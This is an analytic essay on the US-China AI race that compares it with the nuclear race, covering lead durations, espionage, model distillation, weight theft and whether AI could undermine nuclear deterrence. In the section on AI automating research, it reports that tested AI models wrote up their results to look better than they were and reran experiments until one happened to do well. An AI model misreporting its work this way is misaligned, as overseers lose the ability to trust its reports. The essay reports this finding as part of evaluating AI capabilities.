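Amodei largely accepts this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out mass domestic surveillance and propaganda entirely. In his June 2026 essay, he also proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons domestically and requiring such weapons to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders.

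These limits are sensible, but Congress would have to pass many of them before the systems arrived, and a standard argument against passing any is that the race is too urgent. If a democracy has become less democratic by the time it wins the race, there is less reason to want it to lead.

### When a company holds the lead

In 1945 the American lead in nuclear weapons belonged to the government, which owned the bombs and the plants. DuPont built the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In AI, companies own the most advanced models, so "America leads" can mean that a few executives have a capability the American government lacks.

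Anthropic has already clashed with the Department of Defense over autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to War on the Rocks, the company lost its contract because it would not give way, and the department then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. This can reassure people who worry about state power, because a private company refused the military and judges protected it. But it also meant that an unelected chief executive was deciding what the military could do with the country's best technology, which will trouble those more worried about corporate power.

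Amodei lists AI companies among the dangers of AI, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with it alone. He proposes mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on research. They would therefore bind Anthropic and spare most smaller rivals, which weakens the charge. His export controls, however, would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

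### Why it is not worth any risk to be first

Even if it matters a great deal who leads, there is a limit to the risk worth taking. Let $s$ be the probability that a democracy gets to superintelligence first, $A$ the value of that outcome and $B$ the value if an authoritarian state gets there first. Let $x$ be the probability of a catastrophe, such as a major war or losing control of the AI, that leaves nothing of value to either side. The expected value is

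$$(1-x)\,[\,sA + (1-s)B\,].$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, a sprint raises $s$ from 70% to 90%, and the risk of catastrophe without a sprint is 5%. These numbers are made up but quite favourable to sprinting. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe at which the sprint stops being worthwhile.

| Value of an authoritarian lead ($B$) | Highest acceptable risk with a sprint |
|---|---|
| 80 (somewhat worse than a democratic lead) | 9% |
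| 40 (much worse) | 17% |
| 0 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 26% |

Someone who thinks that a Chinese lead would be as bad as human extinction should still refuse a sprint that carries a 30% risk of extinction. The limit also depends on how much the sprint improves the United States' chance of being first. Rendall and colleagues stress that the United States might lose a race it had started. If the sprint raised its chance of being first only to 75%, the limit in the middle row would fall from 17% to 8%.

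Concentration of power has a similar effect if the sprint causes it. If a centralised crash programme has a 20% chance of turning the winning democracy into something as bad as an authoritarian leader, the middle row's limit falls to about 6%, barely above the risk of not sprinting.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about $x$. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control the systems the winner would build. Aschenbrenner also expects extreme danger during the transition, but he wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can slow down. He does not say how high the risk would have to be before the United States should give up on being first.

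## How long a lead lasts

A country can use its lead to slow down only if the lead lasts long enough. The American lead in the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, about half as long as the CIA expected. In late 2026 the best American AI models were probably four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. How useful that lead is depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development.

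### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet bomb programme was small until the end of the war, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his former secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme that eventually employed several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners. Ord compares a bomb programme before Hiroshima to an auction in which losing bidders still pay, because a government that spent too little would lose its money and get no weapon. After Hiroshima, every government knew that spending enough would produce a weapon.

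By then Soviet spies had obtained much of the design. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists first heard of it. In 1943 the Soviets learned through espionage that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Their physicists had ruled out such a reactor because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite. Once they knew others were building one, they quickly found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice.

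Two physicists at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union the most valuable details. Theodore Hall, an American teenager, described the plutonium bomb in October 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, had described it in great detail by October 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

The American government published some of the rest. Groves expected his scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned a public account, the Smyth report, to make clear what was still secret. It came out on 12 August 1945 and mostly confirmed what the spies had reported. But the first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the subject must be important.

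Uranium was a bigger obstacle than information. The Soviets had only a couple of tonnes in 1943, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Soviet troops found uranium in Germany that brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, according to Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head. Mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia supplied more, and low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise.

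Soviet physicists were also very capable. They worked out for themselves that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme missed for two years until the British pointed it out. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

Ord reports common estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By those estimates, it would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spying. The Soviets spent most of the four years after Hiroshima mining uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Stolen documents helped them avoid mistakes in this work but didn't replace it.

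### What American intelligence expected

In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most likely have one in mid-1953. It repeated both dates in a memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. Groves had said the Soviets might need up to twenty years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came much closer in 1946, when they thought that a determined country could repeat the American work in about five years.

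Spying explains only part of the CIA's error. Even if the Soviets had had no spies, the date the CIA thought most likely for their first bomb would have been about two years too late. Groves had expected the uranium shortage to delay the Soviets more than it did, and many officials underrated Soviet industry.

Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) suggests a more general reason, which is that the cost of a technical advance falls quickly with time. The Manhattan Project was expensive mainly because it was rushed, with several methods pursued at once in case some failed. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort knowing which methods worked. Anyone who judges a follower's prospects by what the pioneer spent will therefore overestimate how long the lead will last.

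Leads in later weapons varied widely. This table uses Ord's dates, except for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which it dates to the full two-stage test in 1955.

| Country | Atomic bomb | Years behind the US | Hydrogen bomb | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
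| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The longest lags are weak evidence of how fast a determined rival can move, since France and China started serious programmes only in the mid-1950s. The British case is more informative. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but Britain still took seven years because it had to build its own reactors and plants. A lead in one weapon also did not guarantee a lead in the next. France built an atomic bomb before China but then took eight years to get to a hydrogen bomb, while China took under three and overtook it.

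### Do leaked ideas end a lead?

Based on the success of Soviet spies, Ord expects an AI laboratory's key ideas to reach rivals within about two months to two years, even if its security is as tight as that of Los Alamos. A laboratory that planned to build powerful AI first and then use its lead to work on safety might therefore have almost no time to do so. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the development of AI. He concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, such as a supply of spies who believed in communism, but still guesses that spying will be effective.

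His advice about safety research seems right, but the idea that leaks leave almost no lead fits the history less well. The Soviet Union had the main ideas by 1945 but didn't have a bomb until 1949. Some open publications also helped rivals little. In 1940, American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, but Soviet scientists took no notice until their spies alerted them to plutonium in 1943.

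Leaked information helps a follower catch up only to the extent that a lack of ideas is holding it back. The Soviets were held back more by shortages of uranium and factories, and Chinese AI companies may be held back more by a shortage of chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most useful estimates of the AI gap are in months. Each is the time between the release of a leading Chinese model and the release of the first American model that performed equally well.

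CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, combines many tests into one scale by estimating the difficulty of each task and the capability of each model together. A gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026 CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which had questions that developers could not have seen, and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber tasks it matched an American model from February.

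How far China appears to lag depends heavily on the test. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, which alone would suggest that China had caught up. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

Two widely reported figures measure the gap in score rather than time. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives a 2.7% American lead in March, a gap that Stanford's annual AI Index called "effectively closed".

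The Stanford figure is especially hard to interpret. It comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and its ratings work like those in chess. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. Only the difference between ratings is meaningful on this scale, so expressing the 39-point gap as a percentage of 1,503 is not useful. The gap implies that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

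Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the Norwegian researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle puts them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories are training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index showed a steady gap while CAISI's showed a growing one. Tveit Ihle found a gap similar to CAISI's eight months, which makes bias a less likely explanation for that estimate.

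Other estimates are mostly a little shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It has also compared closed models, which American companies keep to themselves, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025 but four to seven by July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cyber skills. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that is based on Epoch AI's index.

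| Estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 (4 for cyber) |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 |
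| Institute for Progress, 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6.5 |

The gap may have grown since the summer. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a leading index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It suggested the gap could reach nine months, though this was partly a forecast.

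All these estimates leave out models that only a few people can use, so the true American lead may be longer. Seven months is a reasonable central estimate for released models.

A model can rank high and still trail by this much. Kimi K3 came out in July, a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Fable 5 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), and ranked just behind them. But when British and American government testers asked it to turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks, it never took full control in 41 attempts. The best American models did so in 20 of 41 on average (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

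### How the gap closes

Chinese companies can learn from published research, and sometimes just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less computing power. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly showed the Soviet programme that an atomic bomb could work. Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that such imitation can close the whole gap.

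Distillation from a better model's outputs may matter more than spying. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculates that America's advantage in computing power would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, it cut their delay by between a fifth and a third. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute this, and any estimate of how many months a chip advantage is worth is rough.

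A company that relies on distillation will also slow down when the leader does. Amodei, quoted by Qian, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. But if American companies paused and Chinese companies caught up, the Chinese companies would have no better model to copy. If distillation is as important as the Institute for Progress thinks, the United States could pause for somewhat longer than its measured lead before falling far behind.

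Stealing a model's weights would close a lead much faster than distillation. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. A thief would erase the lead in that model within days, whereas the Soviets still had years of construction to do after they received Fuchs's documents. Security at AI companies is far from perfect. AI Central's *A week of new models* reports that in April 2026 a small group used a contractor's credentials to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it, though being able to use the model is much less than having its weights.

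AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that even stolen weights would not let China catch up fully, because it would have fewer chips for running and improving the model. In the group's scenario, China steals finished models and still trails by three to six months through 2028. The theft may not happen, but the forecast fits what happened after the Soviets obtained the bomb's design.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up its lead in that model. Because Chinese companies do this more than American ones, open releases mostly help Chinese laboratories catch up with each other and bring everyone else closer to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the American lead over anyone with enough chips to run the best open-weight model averages only about four months.

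### What keeps the gap open

Chips play the part that uranium played in the 1940s. Chinese companies have got around American export controls by renting computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases because it has less access to chips, while data centres in the region have spare capacity. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which makes the models harder to copy.

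RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. A laboratory with fewer chips may still be able to train one good model by putting most of them into it, but it then has fewer for experiments and customers. Qian adds that this shortage makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, who are less free to try out ideas there and earn about an eighth as much as at American ones. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

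The attempt to corner uranium shows the risk of relying on such controls, because the Soviet Union found more. Advanced chips are harder to replace because making them takes extremely complex machines that only a few companies can build, nearly all of them in the United States and allied countries. But China is making progress. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, and tighter American controls give Chinese companies more reason to buy at home. The controls will probably give the United States more time than the uranium purchases did, but not an indefinite lead.

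### What a lead of seven months is worth

If a measure of capability doubles every $d$ months, a lead of $m$ months means that the leader's score is higher by a factor of

$$2^{m/d}.$$

One such measure is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. That is about ten and a half doublings, or one every four to five months. For software, scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months.

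With a lead of seven months ($m = 7$) and a doubling time of four months ($d = 4$), the leader's models can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the follower's. If the leader's models can handle 12-hour tasks, the follower's can handle tasks of about three and a half hours. If capability doubled only every eight months, the same lead would give a ratio of about 1.8. Epoch AI found that its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a one-month lead is now a larger gap in capability than it was then.

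A 3.4-fold lead in time horizon matters little where returns saturate. Suppose a model can do a share $x/(x+1)$ of some job, where $x$ is its time horizon in hours. The leader's model can then do 92% of the job and the follower's 78%. If both time horizons grow tenfold, the ratio between them stays the same, but the shares rise to 99% and 97%. Similarly, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate.

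The result is very different if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$4 + 4(0.8) + 4(0.8)^2 + \dots = 20\,(1 - 0.8^n)\ \text{months}.$$

Let the follower go through exactly the same process seven months later. Its lag never changes, but the ratio grows enormously.

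| Months since the leader's speed-up began | Ratio with steady four-month doublings | Ratio if each doubling is 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 18 | 3.4 | 107 |

The ratio in the last column becomes infinite at 20 months, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the process before then. But a seven-month lead could briefly give a far larger advantage than four years of nuclear monopoly did, because atomic bombs, unlike AI systems, did almost nothing to help physicists design the next ones. In reality the lead itself might also grow, since the leader would have better AI researchers and more chips to run them on.

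### Can AI do AI research?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch asked two leading American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

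Neither model found anything comparable to the human technique. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain, but its method was much slower. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slower speed and for improvements that came from rerunning almost identical experiments until one happened to do well. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a human would have had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still fell short of its result.

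AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

This is fairly good evidence that AI could not yet run the feedback loop by itself in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about the next year or two, because Owen and Bye tested only one problem and better models came out within weeks. Owen and Bye also think recent models score far higher than models from a year earlier would have.

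AI can also speed up research without doing all of it. Clark argues that it has already automated a major part of the work, since it writes much of the code and increasingly tests it. If coding was a third of the work and now takes no time, research goes only 1.5 times as fast, because people still must do the other two-thirds. Doublings that took four months would then take a little under three, and a seven-month lead would mean a ratio of about 6. That would be a substantial advantage, but much smaller than the runaway lead that would make a few months decisive.

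## Mutual vulnerability and whether AI could end it

A lead in AI would matter far more if it could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that while nuclear deterrence holds, even a state with much better technology cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermined deterrence, the leading state could threaten and dominate its rivals in ways no country can today.

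### How the monopoly became a stalemate

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, but a stalemate took almost twenty more years to develop. By the mid-1950s the United States had thousands of bombs. Soviet bombers sat at a small number of airfields, and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles stood on open launch pads and took hours to prepare. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, White House aide Carl Kaysen sketched a surprise attack on these forces that he thought had a fair chance of working. But a few surviving bombs could still have killed millions of Americans, and President Kennedy never ordered the attack.

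The United States was the first to build a secure second-strike force. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, and the Air Force began keeping about a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* went on patrol with 16 nuclear missiles, and from 1962 the Air Force put hundreds more missiles in concrete silos. The Soviet Union built silos in large numbers from the mid-1960s, and its first comparable submarines entered service in 1967. By about 1970 neither country could expect to disarm the other by striking first.

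The United States was about seven years ahead in submarines of this kind, a much longer lead than it had in the atomic bomb. The lead made the United States safer, but it is hard to see what else it gained. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later counted roughly 5,000 American strategic warheads and about 300 Soviet ones at the time of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. He thought this advantage was useless because some of the 300 would have got through. Kroenig, who argues that the country with the larger arsenal tends to win a crisis, would say that the advantage helped Kennedy get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

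Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) explains why outnumbering an enemy had come to matter less. In most earlier wars, a country had to beat the enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. Bombers had already made this less necessary, and nuclear missiles made it unnecessary. Even a country that is losing on the battlefield, or would certainly lose, can now destroy its opponent's cities. The opponent's extra tanks, money and warheads don't prevent this unless it can use them to destroy the missiles before launch or stop them in flight.

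### Fearon's argument that AGI would not change this

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Schelling's logic would still hold after AGI. His main example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. America's thousands of extra warheads have not enabled it to make Kim Jong Un give up his weapons programme either. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country enormously richer, the wealth would not enable it to conquer a nuclear-armed state.

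He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

North Korea is an imperfect example. Nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, partly because China was its ally and partly because its artillery could hit Seoul. Its arsenal is also small, so it would probably be among the first to become vulnerable as surveillance improves. North Korea does show that great wealth and a large arsenal are not enough to coerce a small nuclear power, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the rich country could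 find all the small country's weapons.

Fearon argues that to escape mutual vulnerability, the leader in AGI would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. This involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. An AGI could run better simulations than people can, but it would have no real data to check them against, so its owner would have little reason to trust its estimate of the odds of success.

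A near-perfect defence would be just as hard to test, and the rival could go around it. Missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with decoys. If no missile could get through, the rival could smuggle in small bombs or release underwater drones near a port. Fearon points out that smugglers get drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to hit its airfields.

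The rival would also have many ways to protect its forces. It could isolate its nuclear command network from the outside world and keep printed code tables as a backup. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, it could put its missile submarines in a large lake, such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not hunt them. A cyberattack that stopped its commanders from sending orders would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

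Fearon allows one exception, an AGI that could control the minds of generals or presidents, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor concern. He also complains that if people can assume AGI has any power that physics allows, no defence is possible and there is nothing left to discuss. This is reasonable, but it does not settle how far AI could get by ordinary engineering.

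### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country's nuclear weapons are in 60 places, and an attacker has a probability $p$ of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is $p^{60}$:

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55, \qquad 0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target has only a 55% chance of destroying all of them, and if the chance per target is 95%, at least one target almost always survives.

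| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive | Chance that at most two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | Over 99.9% |

By the break-even formula for a surprise attack, if the damage from retaliation is 100 and the cost of mounting the attack is 1, an attack with a 55% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 85. If the chance of success is 4.6%, the prize would have to be worth at least about 2,100.

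The last column of the table shows why missile defence matters so much to anyone planning such a strike. At 99%, an attacker that could reliably deal with two survivors would be in a much better position than one that had to leave none. But a single survivor might be a submarine carrying 60 warheads. The same arithmetic would then apply to the warheads, and a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each one would stop all 60 less than 5% of the time.

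Independence is a strong assumption, since real failures often have a shared cause. Suppose there is a 4% chance of some fault that saves every target, such as a bug in the tracking software or a leak that warns the defender. If there is no such fault, the attacker destroys each target with probability 0.95/0.96, or about 99%. Each target's overall chance of destruction is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all 60 is now

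$$0.96 \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.96}\right)^{60} \approx 0.51.$$

That is about eleven times the figure for independent failures. Correlation therefore helps an attacker that needs a perfect result, although it also creates a 4% chance of facing the entire arsenal intact. Correlated failure is probably the most plausible way for AI to threaten deterrence. A single discovery could make every submarine visible at once, and a calculation that assumed independent failures would badly understate that danger. Countries therefore have good reason to keep several kinds of nuclear force, so that no one discovery exposes them all.

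An attacker can't measure the risk of a shared fault without a real test. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo that ran too deep and had faulty detonators, and needed nearly two years of combat to find and fix the problems. An attacker that discovered a fault like this during a nuclear first strike would not get a chance to fix it and try again.

### The case that AI could break the stalemate

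Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within, and much better missile defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, and suggest that the only country to have it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Neither work discusses the engineering in much detail.

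In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, mainly argues that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. If a missile costs \$1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs \$10 million, a country that tries to defend itself will go broke. But much of the price of aerospace hardware comes from design, testing and paperwork. If AI did that work and cut the price of an interceptor to \$100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost \$1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

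A country with such an advantage could work on several of the attacker's problems at once. It could launch a large constellation of radar satellites to find submarines, since radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Other satellites would use lasers, which Pimpale says can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites could also track missile trucks. The attacker could delay the order to retaliate by interfering with early-warning systems and by firing from submarines close to the coast, whose missiles can cover 2,000 km in ten minutes.

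Missile defence would have to improve the most. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, it would stop about 96% of the warheads it targeted, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads. He proposes around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would take two to five years to acquire the ability to strike first.

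This argument is serious because most of the technologies already exist in some form, but several of its assumptions favour the attacker. One is that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival whose AI is seven months behind would be able to design its own cheap missiles and decoys when the leader was only between an eighth and a third of the way through its building programme. The plan therefore needs a lead of years, or one that grows quickly because AI speeds up AI research.

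Orbiting interceptors are also inefficient, because most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping a quick salvo of ten modern North Korean missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors would stop around 60 missiles. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived an extremely successful strike, but not if a large nuclear power launched most of its missiles on warning.

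The scale of the preparations could also make surprise harder to achieve. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be the easiest kind, since in peacetime most missile trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. But a rival that watched 100,000 interceptors go into orbit would probably send out its trucks and submarines. He suggests that an attacker might disguise some of the hardware, for example as a data centre in space, though a spy could then ruin the plan.

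Attacks on command systems don't have this problem, because software needs no factories and a country could prepare it in secret. Fearon's advice to disconnect the network is sensible but incomplete. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged around a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. But that took months, whereas an attack on nuclear forces would have to work everywhere within minutes.

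### Hiding and finding

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will help more with hiding weapons or with finding them. The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken emphasises finding them, and in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) he compares the methods to the phone apps insurers use to learn customers' driving habits. AI can combine many small pieces of data to track a missile or submarine that nobody could reliably track before. Bracken also says that no such advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

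*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve new missile submarines the United States is building would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The example shows how badly a sudden acceleration would fit military planning, but the factor of ten is hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

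The strategist Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that AI could help those who hide as much as those who search. Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that copy the look, heat and radar signature of real equipment. AI could add fake images to a satellite feed, or run underwater drones that sound like a missile submarine. He expects any lead in this contest to be short-lived and hard to assess at the time.

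Even very good AI would struggle with good decoys. Suppose a system could tell a real launcher from a fake 99% of the time, and the attacker destroyed everything the system marked as real. The system would miss one real launcher in a hundred, so the attacker's chance of destroying all 60 would be back to 55%. The attacker could avoid this by attacking the suspected fakes too, but would then use up an expensive weapon on each cheap decoy.

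The late Cold War provides some evidence about how this contest goes. According to Pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. The Soviet Union learned this partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold it secrets for about 17 years. It built quieter submarines, kept many of them in defended waters near home, and put some of its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. The United States was ahead for years, which supports Pimpale's argument, but it could not be sure of destroying the rest of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and never tried.

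Large and varied arsenals like those of the United States and Russia will probably remain survivable unless one country gets years ahead in AI. Smaller arsenals are more vulnerable. North Korea has few launchers and no dependable missile submarines, and South Korea already has plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. China is in between, though it has built more than 300 silos since about 2020.

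### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Code-breaking is an early test of what a lead in AI can yield. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They have not named the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Two days earlier, a British official had confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

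A military planner might be able to use a discovery like this to locate a rival's missile trucks from intercepted messages, or to confuse its commanders with forged ones. Pruet and colleagues had listed code-breaking among the possible threats to stability ten months earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, told operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. These include networks used for military command and control and for weapons, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. There is no public evidence that the weaknesses affect the codes that control nuclear weapons.

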